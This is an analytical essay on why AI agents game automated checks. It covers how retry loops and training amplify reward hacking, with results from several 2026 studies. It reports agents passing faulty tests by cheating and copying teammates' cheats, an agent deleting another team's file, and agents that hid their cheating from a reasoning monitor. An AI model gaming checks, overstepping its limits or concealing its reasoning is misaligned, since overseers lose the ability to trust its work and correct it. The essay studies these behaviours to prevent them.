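Experiments can show whether the chance of a gamed output depends on what the model has learned about the check, which is a narrower question than whether the model intends to game it. If the chance doesn't depend on this learning, selection is enough to explain the gaming. Otherwise, something in the model responds to the check, which may or may not count as intent.

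### How selection magnifies a small tendency

A system can have both problems at once. If an attempt has probability g of gaming the check and passing, and probability a of passing fairly, the gamed share of passing outputs is g/(g + a). When g is 1%, this share is about 2% if half of all attempts pass fairly, and 50% if only 1% do. The next table shows how often a loop that retries until an attempt passes returns a gamed output, assuming independent attempts and g = 1%.

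| Attempts that pass fairly | 1 attempt allowed | 10 allowed | 100 allowed | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| None (impossible task) | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

The model is the same in every cell, and 1% of its first attempts game the check. On easy tasks, a fair solution usually ends the loop before a gamed one appears, but on an impossible task only a gamed output can end it.

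A check that scores on a scale can be worse than a pass/fail check. If gamed outputs always score higher than fair ones, finding a fair solution no longer stops the search, so best-of-100 returns a gamed output 63% of the time, even on tasks the model solves fairly half the time.

### Retries that learn from failure

Many loops show the model which tests failed before it tries again, so the attempts are not independent and g can change from one to the next. If g starts at 1% on an impossible task and doubles after each failure, the loop returns a gamed output within five attempts 28% of the time, compared with 5% if g stays at 1%.

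Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of letting agents submit up to ten times, with feedback on the failed tests. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. On the original tasks, the pass rate rose from 80% to 83%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the agents also got more chances. But ten independent tries with a 33% chance each would give a rate of 98%, so extra chances don't work here as they do in the table. An agent that didn't cheat on a task at first mostly didn't cheat on it later.

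Letting agents stop and flag a task for a human affected cheating more than the feedback did. If a loop can end only with a pass, an agent has no honest way to finish an impossible task. With the option to stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied more directly how earlier attempts influence later ones. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test and were told not to write code to pass it. The models' weights never changed. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents cheated nearly as often when the cheat was presented as their own earlier attempt, with 72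 of 84 using it again.

A strict check doesn't prevent this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the team's record then cheated, though the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or that it may give them working code for a test that every correct program fails. Both explanations seem to matter. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted", which fits the first, but most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected", which fits the second.

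In a retry loop, leaving a failed attempt to game the check in the conversation can therefore make another attempt more likely. Starting afresh helps reduce this risk. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when the same conversation moved on to another problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

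### Training on what the check accepts

Developers often train a model on the outputs that a check selects, which can turn a selection effect into a tendency of the model. In the example where 1% of attempts game the check and 1% pass fairly, suppose training makes the model imitate its own passing outputs perfectly. Half of its first attempts would then game the check, up from 1% before training, although the gamed share of passes would still be 50%.

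Reinforcement learning can also change the share itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training that rewards every pass equally, with a fixed check that accepts all correct outputs and some wrong ones. Let s be the chance that an output passes and q the gamed share of passes. They show that the log-odds of q, ln(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate

s(1 − s)(L + B).

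B is never negative and, other things equal, grows with q, because outputs that are already common among the passes contribute more to the training signal. L measures whether learning to write correct outputs rather than rejected ones also makes the model more likely to write gamed ones, and it can be positive or negative. In the simplest case, where training adjusts one weight for each of three kinds of output (correct, gamed and rejected), L = −1 and B = 2q, so the gamed share grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. Training would therefore make gaming the norm on tasks where gamed passes outnumber fair ones, but it would remove the 2% of gamed passes on easy tasks.

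Moya and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model started from examples in which correct and gamed answers were equally common. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In the simplest case, an even start would balance exactly, so L was probably less favorable here, perhaps because copying a hint is easier to learn than the rules.

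Reinforcement learning can amplify a very weak tendency to game a check. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to game a flawed check during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 examples before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of these examples (1.2%) showed gaming. Two Qwen models still almost never gamed the check when reinforcement learning began, but their gaming rate rose to 80 to 90% during it. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, so a flawed check and a few examples of gaming don't always lead a model to game the check.

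*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a control for the possibility that reinforcement learning on code encourages cheating even when the tasks are sound. After training on tasks that rewarded gaming, two models cheated on 52% and 13% of the short impossible problems from *ImpossibleBench*. After training on ordinary coding tasks, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. Most of the learned gaming therefore came from what the check rewarded.

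But collecting more false passes doesn't always produce a worse model. In Rao and colleagues' experiment with corrupted reference answers, the loop that drew 16 answers per problem matched far more of the planted wrong answers than the loop that drew two. Yet after four rounds of training, the 16-answer loop's model scored 19.1% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 12.7% for the two-answer loop's model. The 16-answer loop had also collected about four times as many training examples, most of them presumably sound.

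### Tests that separate the causes

On a first attempt there is nothing to select from and no feedback to learn from, so any gaming comes from the model and its instructions. Vaid found that the instructions can matter a great deal. In one group of 68 agents working alone, the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The sentence gave no hint about how to cheat, but 30 of the agents cheated on their first attempt. Of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record in front of them and instructions without that sentence, 4 cheated on their first attempt.

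In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of single runs. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Selection at the time of use can't explain this almost eightyfold difference between models, because nobody picked the best of several runs, but selection during training might.

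These rates cover more than check-gaming. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using. Rates also depend heavily on the setting. GPT-5's rate was 76% on one kind of impossible task and 2.9% on another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

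A low rate of gaming per run also doesn't guarantee a low rate for a loop. If an agent games the check in 0.8% of independent runs on an impossible task, a loop that allows 100 runs will return a gamed output 55% of the time. This can be tested by varying the number of runs allowed, N. With a fixed model and independent attempts on such a task, the loop's rate should follow 1 − (1 − g)^N, where g is the rate per run. A faster rise suggests that attempts are influencing each other, and a slower rise suggests that some tasks are gamed more often than others.

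The third approach is to change only what the model knows about the check or what its instructions say about it. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible problems when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests, but on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. With the second prompt, o3 cheated on 33%. Selection can't explain such differences between prompts, because the tests and the number of submissions stayed the same. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to test whether warnings also prevent exploits they don't mention.

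Hiding the tests reveals less about an agent's intent than it seems to, because an agent can't edit a file it can't reach, whatever its intent. It is still a sensible precaution. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends secret measures against adversaries of ordinary ability, though not against superintelligent ones. Secrecy doesn't help with the unfinished sorting loop, because its author never knew the tests. Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding tests made agents worse at the original tasks. They found that letting agents read but not edit the tests restored that performance, but stopped only some kinds of cheating.

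### Blame and repair

If first attempts are almost never gamed but the outputs the system finally selects often are, the selection process is mainly at fault. The model didn't cheat when it wrote the unfinished sorting loop, so blaming it makes little sense and training it not to cheat won't help. The developer can instead add longer lists to the test suite or allow fewer attempts.

When a model has a small tendency to game the check, retraining it and limiting its attempts are interchangeable to some extent. On an impossible task with 100 attempts, retraining the model so that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of gaming the check, instead of 1%, lowers the chance of a gamed result from 63% to 10%. Allowing the original model only ten attempts has the same effect and costs less.

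A better selector doesn't remove a model's learned tendency to game the check. It may reject every gamed output, but the model will keep producing them, and they will get through wherever someone uses the model with a weaker check. Some of the harm also happens before any check runs, as with the agent that deleted another team's file, where rejecting the agent's work doesn't restore the file.

Retraining needs a signal that distinguishes gamed outputs from correct ones. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of training with a flawed check can't provide this signal, since the record would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Someone has to find out independently which accepted outputs are correct. In their digit experiment, checking a random quarter of the accepted answers and training against the errors raised accuracy on test prompts to 95.2%, compared with 97.2%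 when they checked all of them.

Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can backfire for the same reason that best-of-N does. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues added a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimization, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. A monitor is also an imperfect check, so training against it favors the cheating it misses. The reasoning can therefore become misleading even if the model never set out to deceive.
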